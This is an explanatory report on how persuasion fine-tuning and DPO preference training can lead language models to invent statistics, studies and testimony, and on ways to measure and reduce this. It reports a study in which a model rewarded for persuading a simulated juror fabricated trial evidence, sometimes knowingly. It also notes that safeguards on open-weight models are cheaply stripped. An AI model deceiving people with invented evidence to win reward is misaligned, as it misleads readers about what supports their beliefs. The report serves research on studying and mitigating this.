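# Fine-tuning language models to produce persuasive but fabricated evidence: the risk and its measurement

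## What persuasion training is and what counts as fabricated evidence

Persuasion training is any training that aims to make a language model better at changing beliefs, done after the model has learned to predict text. Researchers have used it to produce models that argue about politics or prosecute historical criminal cases. Such training can push a model towards answers full of facts and figures without checking that they are real. Fabricated evidence is a statistic, study, quotation, source or event that a model uses to support a claim, but that does not exist or is missing from the record the model had to work from.

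Suppose someone asks whether a town should lower the speed limit on its residential streets to 20 miles an hour. One answer is: "Probably yes. Slower cars stop in a shorter distance, and people hit at low speed are more likely to survive." Another answer says yes and adds: "A 2019 study by the Northern Institute for Road Safety found that child casualties fell by 43% within two years in towns that made the change. Its lead author, Dr Helen Marsh, called it 'the cheapest life-saving measure a council can adopt'." The institute, the figure and Dr Marsh are made up for this example. A reader who does not know that may well prefer the second answer, and a developer can train a model on that preference.

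A preference judgement records which of two answers a reader preferred, but not why. The reader may have liked the answer's length, a percentage it gave, or an expert it named. A model trained on many such judgements becomes more likely to produce whatever the preferred answers have in common. If they usually contain studies and percentages, the model will include more of both. Whether the studies exist doesn't affect the training unless someone checks and takes the result into account when judging the answers.

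### Training after pre-training

Developers first pre-train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next word well across a vast body of text. Some of that text is advertising, speeches and argument. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) point out that a model could learn persuasive styles from this text alone. Developers then shape the model further, and several of their ordinary methods can be used to make it more persuasive.

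In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example answers and adjusts it to make those answers more probable. For persuasion, the examples might be conversations that changed somebody's mind. The model would then learn to imitate both the sound arguments and the dubious statistics in them.

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, like the two answers about the speed limit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, compared with the same ratio in a frozen copy of the model.

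A reward model is a separate model that learns to score answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained one to predict how far a reply would shift the belief of the person in the conversation. At each turn, their system generated several candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-n selection, changes which reply is sent without changing the model that writes the replies.

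Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model itself: the model produces an answer, the answer earns a reward, and the training makes high-earning behaviour more frequent. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, applied it to a game with a "sender" and a "receiver", both language models. The sender played the prosecutor in an old criminal trial. The receiver played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three turns. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the sender's reward was

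μ₃ − μ₀,

where μ₀ is the receiver's belief in conviction at the start and μ₃ its belief after the third turn. A sender that moved the receiver from 0.1 to 0.8 earned 0.7, and it earned the same 0.7 with testimony from the trial or with testimony it had made up.

### False, unsupported, misrepresented and fabricated claims

The old trials are useful because each comes with a fixed list of evidence. Wei and colleagues took them from the 1674 to 1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. In one, Francis Smith was indicted for murdering Thomas Millwood on 3 January 1804. According to the evidence, a rumour of a ghost had alarmed Hammersmith for about five weeks before the killing. Millwood's relative Mrs Fulbrooke testified that she had warned him about his white clothing. A prosecutor could go wrong with this evidence in different ways.

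| Kind of claim | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | It contradicts the facts | "Nobody in Hammersmith had heard of a ghost before the killing." |
| Unsupported | It comes with no evidence, and may be true or false | "Smith was a man of quick temper." |
| Misrepresented | It distorts evidence that does exist | "Mrs Fulbrooke had warned Millwood about Smith." |
| Fabricated | It offers evidence that is not in the record | "No one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd." |

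The first three examples are illustrations. The last comes from the study by Wei and colleagues, who use it to show how they question a model about its own fabrications. An unsupported claim differs only slightly from a fabricated one, and the difference depends on whether the speaker appears to be offering evidence. A juror can discount a remark about Smith's temper as a bare assertion, but a sentence about what people did or did not report that night appears to be part of the evidence.

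A fabricated claim can also happen to be true. The sender may have been right, for example, that nobody in Hammersmith reported a phantom on 3 January. Wei and colleagues classify fabrications as "False Information", but they test whether the provided evidence supports the claim, so this one would still count as fabricated if a historian later confirmed it.

The test is harder to apply outside a closed record. There is no complete list of road-safety studies, so a checker who can't find Dr Marsh's has reason to suspect that it was invented, but no proof. Fact-checkers in open conversations therefore tend to rate whether a claim is accurate, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for hundreds of thousands of claims. These ratings count honest mistakes, outdated figures and invented studies together, so the share of inaccurate claims is not a rate of fabrication.

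### Persuasion without falsehood, and invented support for true conclusions

A persuasive answer can be entirely true. Jones and Bergen define rational persuasion as influence that appeals openly to reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation as influence that covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The short answer about the speed limit is rational persuasion, since the reader can follow the point about stopping distances and test it against what she knows. In the trials of Hackenburg and colleagues, where models argued about British politics, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the trials with university colleagues and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is a correlation, and according to AISI's article on the results,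 *How do AI models persuade?*, it does not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. A model that makes more claims may run out of reliable facts.

The conclusion of an argument can also be true when its source is invented. Lower speed limits may well save lives even though Dr Marsh is made up. But the reader is wrong about what supports her belief. She holds it more firmly than her evidence justifies, and she may repeat the 43% figure at a council meeting. Close reading won't help her, because the argument would be a good one if the study existed. Fabricated evidence looks like rational persuasion but hides the one fact the reader would need to judge it. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give a one-sided selection of true facts as an example, but an invented study is clearly manipulative.

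How much persuasion training threatens truth depends partly on whether AI systems are equally capable of inducing true and false beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad assessment of the evidence on AI risks, lists this question among its evidence gaps. If true claims are easier to argue for, a reward for changing minds would favour truth to some degree by itself. Jones and Bergen mention this hopeful possibility, in which valid arguments outcompete specious ones once every side has a persuasive machine. Without such an advantage for true claims, the reward does not favour truth, and any protection has to come from elsewhere.

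### Hallucination and deception

Common definitions of lying require a belief and an intention, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have either. Wei and colleagues avoid this dispute by classifying each fabricated claim according to the model's own answer about it. They take a fabricated claim from the sender model's argument, show that model the case and the evidence, and ask whether the claim is a true fact about the case. If the model answers yes, they count the claim as a hallucination, meaning a falsehood or unsupported statement that the model does not identify as one. If it answers no, having presented the claim to the juror as true, they count it as deception.

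When Wei and colleagues ask models whether their fabricated claims are true, the answer depends on how the question is asked. In one version, the model sees only the question. In the other, it first sees the conversation up to the fabrication, and a judge then interrupts and demands a truthful answer for the court record. Models accepted their own fabrications more often in the second version. The same claim can therefore count as deception when the question stands alone and as hallucination when the model is still playing the prosecutor, so a rate for either is hard to interpret without knowing how the question was worded. Wei and colleagues conclude that both deception and hallucination occur.

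Jones and Bergen use "deception" more broadly, for any manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can produce true output but selectively produces misleading output when a reward or instruction favours it. A hallucinated study that fools a reader can be deception in their broad sense, but not in the sense used by Wei and colleagues. They use the broad sense because experiments often do not show why a model produced a falsehood, and because the reason matters little for some harms, such as the pollution of public information.

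### Two forms of the risk

Researchers commonly divide AI risks into misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and misalignment, where a system causes harm that no user intended. Fabricated evidence can arise from either.

In the first form, someone trains a model to persuade regardless of truth. A propagandist or fraudster needs a model he can modify, such as an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Hackenburg and colleagues note that many small models of this sort run on a laptop. When their reward model chose the replies, a model of 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial system. They infer that actors with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and so bypass the safeguards on commercial ones. AISI draws a similar conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*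 of December 2025, and adds that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, while its developer can no longer repair it.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, give a second indication of the resources persuasion training requires. They fine-tuned another 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive writing, an approach they describe as "computationally accessible", and showed its texts to American volunteers. The fine-tuned model moved attitudes 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model had before that stage. A further stage of preference training brought no significant gain. They had not preregistered the study, and it is more useful here for showing how little equipment the work took than for the exact size of the effect.

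Persuasion training takes data as well as computing power. The reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues was a fine-tuned GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which human participants stated their opinions before and after. The low cost of tuning a small model is well established, but the cost of a good measure of persuasion depends on what data an actor can get.

In the second form, a developer rewards convincing answers and unintentionally gets fabricated evidence. Jones and Bergen explain that human raters may try to reward helpful answers but end up rewarding ones that only seem helpful. Because no rater can verify every claim, an argument can earn the top rating just by being plausible. Wei and colleagues saw this effect when they rewarded persuasion directly. They never told the sender to fabricate, but its fabrications per game rose to more than four times the earlier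 level. They are concerned about ordinary commercial work, because developers now train models to negotiate and run businesses, which requires persuasion.

Training a model to persuade can also affect how it behaves on other subjects. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter open model became more likely to attempt persuasion on conspiracy topics without being asked after it was fine-tuned on harmless persuasive material. Its score for such attempts rose from 23% to 59%. The test did not check whether the evidence the model used was real, so the result is evidence about the spread of persuasive behaviour, not about fabrication.

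The two forms may share a training objective. A propagandist and a maker of sales assistants could both reward a model for how much it increases a person's belief in a claim. They would differ in what they did when they discovered that the model had invented studies.

AISI states that there is "currently little evidence" of anyone using such systems maliciously to persuade people at scale, but that this may change as the technology advances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar view of manipulation by AI-generated content, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Attempts are easier to find. Jones and Bergen cite a network of some 600 accounts, run with language models, that published over 130,000 posts on X to influence the 2024 American election. Hackenburg, Wagner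 and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that political campaigns and covert influence operations "now reportedly" use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

These reports are compatible with AISI's statement because they document that the models were used, not that they changed anyone's mind, and they do not establish that anyone had trained the models for persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that ethical limits make it hard to study manipulation under realistic conditions, which is another reason evidence is scarce. AISI was also writing about malicious use, so its statement does not cover a commercial assistant that cites an invented study because convincing answers earned more reward.

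## What preference training learns from long and short answers

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a simpler alternative to the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on people's choices, using a single formula.

### The DPO loss

The derivation begins with a model of the reader. Suppose that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). The chance that a reader prefers answer y_w (the winner) to answer y_l (the loser) then depends on the difference between their rewards:

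P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward difference of 2 gives the higher-reward answer a probability of 0.88. This preference model is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952.

The derivation also needs the developer's aim. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and let π_ref(y | x) be the probability in the frozen copy. The developer wants a high average reward from a model that stays close to the copy. She therefore maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. A larger β makes drifting away from the copy more costly. The best model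 under this rule is the frozen copy with each probability scaled up or down according to the reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO then puts the model in training in the place of π* and adjusts θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

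L = −log σ(βΔ),

Δ = log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_l | x)) − log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, call Δ the margin. It measures how much training has widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers relative to the frozen copy. The full loss is the average over all pairs.

The loss in this formula depends only on a prompt, two answers, the probabilities that two models give them, and β, so it has no term for whether an answer is true. When training starts, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, for every pair. A pair whose chosen answer cites a real road-safety study therefore has the same loss, and gets the same weight at the first step, as a pair whose chosen answer cites the invented Dr Marsh. If someone looked up the study, the result can affect training only by changing which answer is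 labelled "chosen".

### How length enters the loss

In a longer version of the speed-limit example, the chosen answer, which cites studies, has 400 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the rejected answer has 40. β is 0.1, the value that Yamamoto and Kawahara use. After some training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 12 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 8. The margin Δ is therefore 12 + 8 = 20, βΔ is 2, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to −log σ(2) = 0.127. The pair now has little further effect on the model, because its weight in each update is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

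A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The same change in that sum is therefore a smaller average change per token in a long answer than in a short one.

| | Long chosen answer | Short rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 400 | 40 |
| Change in log-probability | +12 nats | −8 nats |
| Average change per token | +0.03 nats | −0.2 nats |
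| Effect on an average token | 3% more probable | 18% less probable |

Raising each token's log-probability by 0.03 nats adds 1.2 nats to the total for a 40-token answer and 12 nats for a 400-token answer. A model can therefore reduce the loss on a long chosen answer by making each token very slightly more probable. The total doesn't show which tokens produced the gain. The 12 nats could come from the name of a real institute, or from stock phrases such as "a study found that" and "within two years", which fit any study, real or not.

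### When several features change together

The chosen answer in this pair is longer than the rejected one, contains more checkable claims and sounds more confident. If these features always occur together in the chosen answers, the preference data don't indicate which of them the developer wanted.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) studies a simplified "log-linear" policy, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant. The margin is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers' features. Suppose that in every pair the chosen answer scores one point higher on length, density of evidence and confidence. The margin is w₁ + w₂ + w₃, where the w's are the weights that training has added to the three features. A model with weights (20, 0, 0), which favors only length, and one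 with weights (0, 20, 0), which favors only evidence, both have a margin of 20 and a loss of 0.127 on every pair in the data. The two models behave differently only when a user asks for something the data never contained, such as a short answer with one good source.

In real data, some short answers win, but Moya and colleagues show that training can still put weight on length in two ways. First, at the first training step, each feature's weight moves in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers. If chosen answers are longer on average, the weight on length grows immediately, whatever the readers' reasons for choosing them. The second way, which they call leakage, happens when length correlates with quality across the pairs. Some of the weight that belongs to quality then ends up on length, even if long and short answers win equally often.

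Both routes depend only on averages and correlations in the source of the data. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not change them, so a bigger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong weights. The proof assumes small margins and a log-linear policy, and real language models are not log-linear. But Moya and colleagues report finding the same pattern in experiments with neural networks and large language models.

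A feature is "spurious" if it goes with the label in training but should not decide what the model does later. Length fits this definition well, but evidence fits it poorly, because a reader who prefers an answer with a real study is right to do so. Only the appearance of evidence is spurious, and separating it from real evidence requires a particular kind of preference pair.

| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What a model can learn |
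|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 400 tokens, three studies, confident | 40 tokens, no studies, cautious | Any mixture of length, evidence and confidence |
| Length-matched | 200 tokens, three studies | 200 tokens of explanation in the same tone, no studies | To cite studies, real or not |
| Real against invented | 200 tokens, three real studies | The same text with three invented studies | To prefer real studies |
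| Tie | A long version of some content in half the cases, a short one in the other half | The other version | That length should not matter |

The third row is the only one where an answer wins because it is true. These pairs are also the most expensive, because the two answers look alike and someone has to look up the studies. The model must also have retained some information about which studies exist. Otherwise it will learn whatever else distinguishes the winning answers from the losing ones. For example, if the invented studies happen to report rounder percentages, it can learn to avoid round percentages.

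### Experiments on length and style

A brief search found no published experiment that trained a model to prefer long, evidence-rich answers over short ones and then examined the evidence in its output. The claim that such training leads to more invented evidence is therefore an inference from related work. The closest experiments study length and style, and none counts invented sources.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) shows that DPO made a model's answers longer, as it usually does. The researchers used two reward models to choose the preferred answer in each training pair, then trained Gemma2, an open Google model, on the results. Its average answer to a standard set of test questions grew from 1,323 tokens to 1,538 with one reward model and 1,612 with the other. The researchers' measure of bold type also rose, from 14.8 to 21.2 and 18.6,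 respectively.

Longer messages can be more persuasive even when the extra text adds nothing. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), one language model tried to persuade another, and the rate of successful persuasion rose from 46.3% to 65.8% when the persuader's message included its private reasoning. Meaningless padding and repeated answers had a similar and sometimes larger effect, although reasoning that did not match the question made the message less persuasive. The receivers were models, and people may be less easily persuaded by padding. But developers often use a model to judge which of two answers is better, and a judge with this weakness would produce preference labels that favor longer answers.

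Yamamoto and Kawahara describe the opposite case, in which the shorter answers are preferred. They wanted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about 265 articles from memory, and had first trained it on a large amount of synthetic text about them. For the preference stage, the chosen answer was a reference answer and the rejected answer was the model's own attempt at the same question. The rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of the pairs, and on average 2.2 to 3.5 times as long. The pairs were meant to teach accuracy, but a judge model rated about two thirds of the rejected answers as factually correct, so in most pairs the two answers differed only in style.

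After ordinary DPO, the average answer on the multiple-choice test fell from 28 words to 15, and the median from 11 to 5. A typical answer was just "Answer: B.", although the prompt asked for reasoning first. Accuracy fell slightly, from 56.2% to 54.6%. Yamamoto and Kawahara explain that training the model against long, correct answers also trains it against giving reasons. DPO's effect is smaller than it sounds, because the model had mostly stopped giving reasons before DPO began.

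A run with twice the learning rate gave different results. Its answers averaged 223 words, and only 64% had a usable format. The pairs favour short answers from the first step, but a model that has moved too far from its starting point can end up with behaviour that none of the pairs favoured.

Yamamoto and Kawahara then swapped the labels in every pair where the rejected answer was factually correct, so that the long answer became the preferred one. There were twice as many swapped pairs as ordinary ones, so they gave each swapped pair about half the weight, which in theory made the two pressures on style cancel out. In practice the model became much wordier. At its best point in training, its answers averaged 200 words, it recalled the story before choosing an option, and it scored 59.2%. By the end of training its answers averaged 382 words, and 14% of them repeated themselves until they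 hit the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that the pressures cancel only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair, whereas the rejected answers varied widely in length.

Training with these long answers is the closest this literature comes to the training this report examines. The length gave the model room to reach facts it had stored, and it correctly answered 443 questions that both the untreated model and ordinary DPO got wrong. It also got 303 wrong that they got right. Its wrong answers were typically coherent and as confident as its correct ones, so a reader couldn't tell them apart by style. The accuracy score counts only the option chosen, so it doesn't measure how many details in the longer answers were invented.

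A Stanford student project studied persuasion more directly, but it is weak evidence. In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) used a 12-billion-parameter model to write new answers to prompts from a public preference dataset in a persuasive, authoritative or sycophantic tone. They used these as the chosen answers, kept the original rejected answers, and trained a model of only half a billion parameters on each set. The model trained on persuasive answers addressed users directly and praised their ideas, while the one trained on authoritative answers wrote longer answers in a more confident tone. In a judge model's ratings, relevance and factuality fell the most from their levels before DPO.

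In a comparison on 50 examples, the persuasive version beat the original base model 40% of the time, and the authoritative version beat it 54% of the time. Before DPO, the win rate was 82%. Fifty comparisons are too few to distinguish small differences, and nobody measured whether the persuasive model persuaded anyone. The pairs were also flawed, as described above, because the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones in author as well as tone.

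In the one relevant trial with human readers, Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments for the same claim by how far each had changed readers' opinions, not by length. The preference stage that used these pairs brought no significant gain.

### Correcting for length

Researchers first treated the effect of length as a flaw to correct in the training loss. In 2024, Park and colleagues added a term to the loss for the difference in length between the two answers. This term accounts for part of the reader's choice, so training does less to make the model wordier.

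In the same year Lu and colleagues proposed SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each answer in a pair. It randomly picks as many token positions from each answer as the shorter one has, and sums the log-probabilities at those positions only. In the speed-limit example, SamPO would keep all 40 tokens of the short answer and 40 of the 400 in the long one. The long answer's gain would shrink from 12 nats to about 1.2, which would reduce the margin from 20 to 9.2 and raise the loss from 0.127 to 0.335. The model could then no longer get a low loss through tiny changes spread over a long text.

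Neither method makes a model's answers the right length. When Yamamoto and Kawahara tried SamPO on their pairs, accuracy rose slightly, from 56.2% before the preference stage to 57.3%, but the answers shrank to two words. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, a length penalty on one of the reward models shortened Gemma2's answers to 1,194 tokens, below their starting length. The same penalty raised the use of exclamation marks above the level that DPO had reached without it, so correcting one surface feature can still leave training pushing the model toward another.

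Moya and colleagues propose a more general remedy, tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in surface features and marks each answer as preferred half the time. If the model has learned to favour long answers so strongly that βΔ is 2 on such a pair, the loss is 0.127 when the long answer is marked as preferred and 2.127 when the short one is, for an average of 1.127. The average loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the model favours neither answer. Training on ties therefore reduces any preference based on length, without a penalty that has to be tuned.

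In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that some ties help more than others. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between its two answers. When they chose the ties on which the model had the strongest preference, or estimated each tie's effect directly, they needed fewer ties than with random selection to get a comparable improvement.

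Ties depend on somebody's judgement that two answers are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about this research, distinguishes between answers that look good at a glance, answers that look good on careful inspection, and answers that are good. The person who replied agrees that ties can reduce a model's reliance on first impressions but cannot take it past what careful inspection reveals. This limit matters a great deal for invented studies, because a labeller who reads carefully but looks nothing up may judge an answer with a real study and one with an invented study to be equally good. Training on that pair as a tie would teach the model to favour neither answer.

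### Putting factuality into the labels and the loss

Some methods add the missing information about factuality to training. In 2024, Tian and colleagues ranked answers by factuality and trained on the ranking. FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, uses separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions. Mask-DPO, by Gu and colleagues, gives less weight to the false parts of an answer. Each method needs an additional model, several training stages or detailed labels.

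*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method, F-DPO, which needs one label per answer, h = 0 if the answer is factual and h = 1 if it is not. The paper illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of Australia. A reader may prefer a fluent sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra", and ordinary DPO will then train the model towards answering Sydney.

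F-DPO makes two changes. First, it flips the labels when the chosen answer is not factual and the rejected one is, so Canberra becomes the chosen answer. Second, for every pair with a factual chosen answer and a non-factual rejected one, it replaces the margin Δ with Δ − λ, where λ is a penalty that Chaduvula and colleagues set to 100. All other pairs keep the ordinary loss.

In the earlier example, with β at 0.1 and a margin of 20, ordinary DPO had a loss of 0.127, and the pair had little effect left on the model. F-DPO's penalty subtracts 100 from the margin, so βΔ becomes −8 and the loss rises to about 8. The pair now affects the model roughly eight times as strongly, and this effect falls to half its maximum only when the margin before the subtraction reaches 100 nats. Pairs in which truth decides the winner therefore dominate the training.

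Chaduvula and colleagues built 45,000 training pairs from a public dataset. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to label answers for factuality, and a language model to create more non-factual answers by inserting errors into correct ones. They then trained seven open models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' answers from 0 to 10. Their "hallucination rate" is the share of answers that scored below 5, whether or not the trained model would have detected the error.

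| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual, as one would expect if readers' preferences and the truth sometimes conflict. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven. Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than it started, although Chaduvula and colleagues describe the improvement over the untreated models as consistent. In Qwen2.5-14B, label flipping alone cut the rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the penalty alone cut it to 3.2%, and the two together cut it to 0.8%.

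The gains were much smaller on other questions. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, the models made few errors to begin with and F-DPO changed little. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the researchers' own test set, got worse on AlpacaEval, where its error rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on questions with a single correct option from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. Unlike the others, this result doesn't depend on a judge model, because the questions have fixed answers, but it covers only one model.

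GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could have improved its score by learning the judge's biases. The judge's scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample (correlation 0.8), but the published examples suggest that it did not grade factuality alone. When a model trained with ordinary DPO agreed to help break a government agency's encryption, the judge gave the answer a factuality score of 1 because it promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model refused and got a 9. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from better refusals.

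The labels also cover more than fabrication. The labelling instructions count an answer as non-factual if it contains an error or an invented detail, or if it is vague or incomplete. A short, cautious answer can fail this test while a long, detailed one passes, and label flipping would then reward the length and detail it was meant to limit. Each answer gets only one label, so an answer with nine real studies and one invented study gets the same label as one with ten invented studies.

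The penalty also does not apply to pairs in which both answers are non-factual, which made up 10,000 of the 45,000 pairs. On these pairs, F-DPO trains the model towards whichever false answer the readers preferred. When Chaduvula and colleagues removed them in a separate test on five models, hallucination rates rose in three models and fell in two, so it is unclear whether these pairs do harm.

The judge's most important limitation in detecting invented evidence is its lack of sources. GPT-4o-mini received only the question and the answer, so it had to decide whether a claim was true from what it had learned in training. It would probably catch the error about Sydney. To catch the invented Northern Institute for Road Safety, it would have to recognize every real institute of that kind or treat unfamiliar ones as suspect. The second approach would also lead it to reject real but obscure studies.

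## Why the added evidence can be invented

An answer with invented evidence can win under the DPO loss, but that doesn't explain why a model would invent any. A model trained to give long, well-supported answers could cite only real studies, or stop when it ran out of them. Researchers have suggested three reasons it may do neither. Training on answers that contain unfamiliar facts may teach the model to imitate the look of evidence. The model may have learned too few reliable facts to fill a long answer. Or graders may reward it for citing sources they never check. All three could apply at once. The evidence is strongest for the first, but the experiments count all factual errors together, without counting invented studies separately.

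### Learning the form of evidence without the content

If a training answer cites a real road-safety study that was not in the model's pre-training data, the model can memorise the study, or it can learn only the stock phrasing. It can then use that phrasing on other subjects, where the institutes and percentages it cites may be invented.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test of a related suspicion, that training on new facts makes a model less accurate about facts it already knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out which facts the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, prompting it with ten different sets of worked examples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as happened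 for 36% of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

Early in training the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had learned few of them. The harm came later. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on new questions at its best point and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues summarised all their runs in one equation:

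accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the number of known facts the model has fitted, as a share of the training set, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, fitting all of it costs 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. In the run with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage also extended to types of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without any basis in what it knew. When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", the model answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% even with longer training. The study covered one model and short answers, and it did not test DPO.

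Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what a model produces when it has no answer. They proposed that fine-tuning teaches it a "blind guess", the one distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss on all unfamiliar training examples if the model ignores the question:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for each.

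They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model's answers moved closer to an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. In a trivia experiment, the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random training questions instead, the model's refusals no longer depended on how familiar the new questions were.

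A model's blind guess at a citation would be a typical one, with a plausible institute, a recent year and a fairly impressive percentage, like Dr Marsh's study. This is an inference from the work of Kang and colleagues, who did not test citations but showed that models copy the form of unfamiliar training answers when they lack the content.

Later work has confirmed the harm but disputed its cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained no unknown facts.

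To find out why learning new facts makes a model less accurate on old ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were simply learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should reduce its accuracy equally. After a million facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the city-like names and by no more than 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts and four increasing degrees of resemblance to real names, the drops were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones, so that learning Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan there too.

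This result undercuts the explanation that Gekhman and colleagues gave for forgetting, but it doesn't contradict the findings on blind guesses. Kaplan and colleagues tested questions that the model used to get right, while Kang and colleagues also tested questions it could never answer. A model that must support a claim on an obscure subject faces the second kind of question. Interference could still make the problem worse, because training on many unfamiliar institutes with realistic names might damage the model's memory of real ones. None of these studies tested that.

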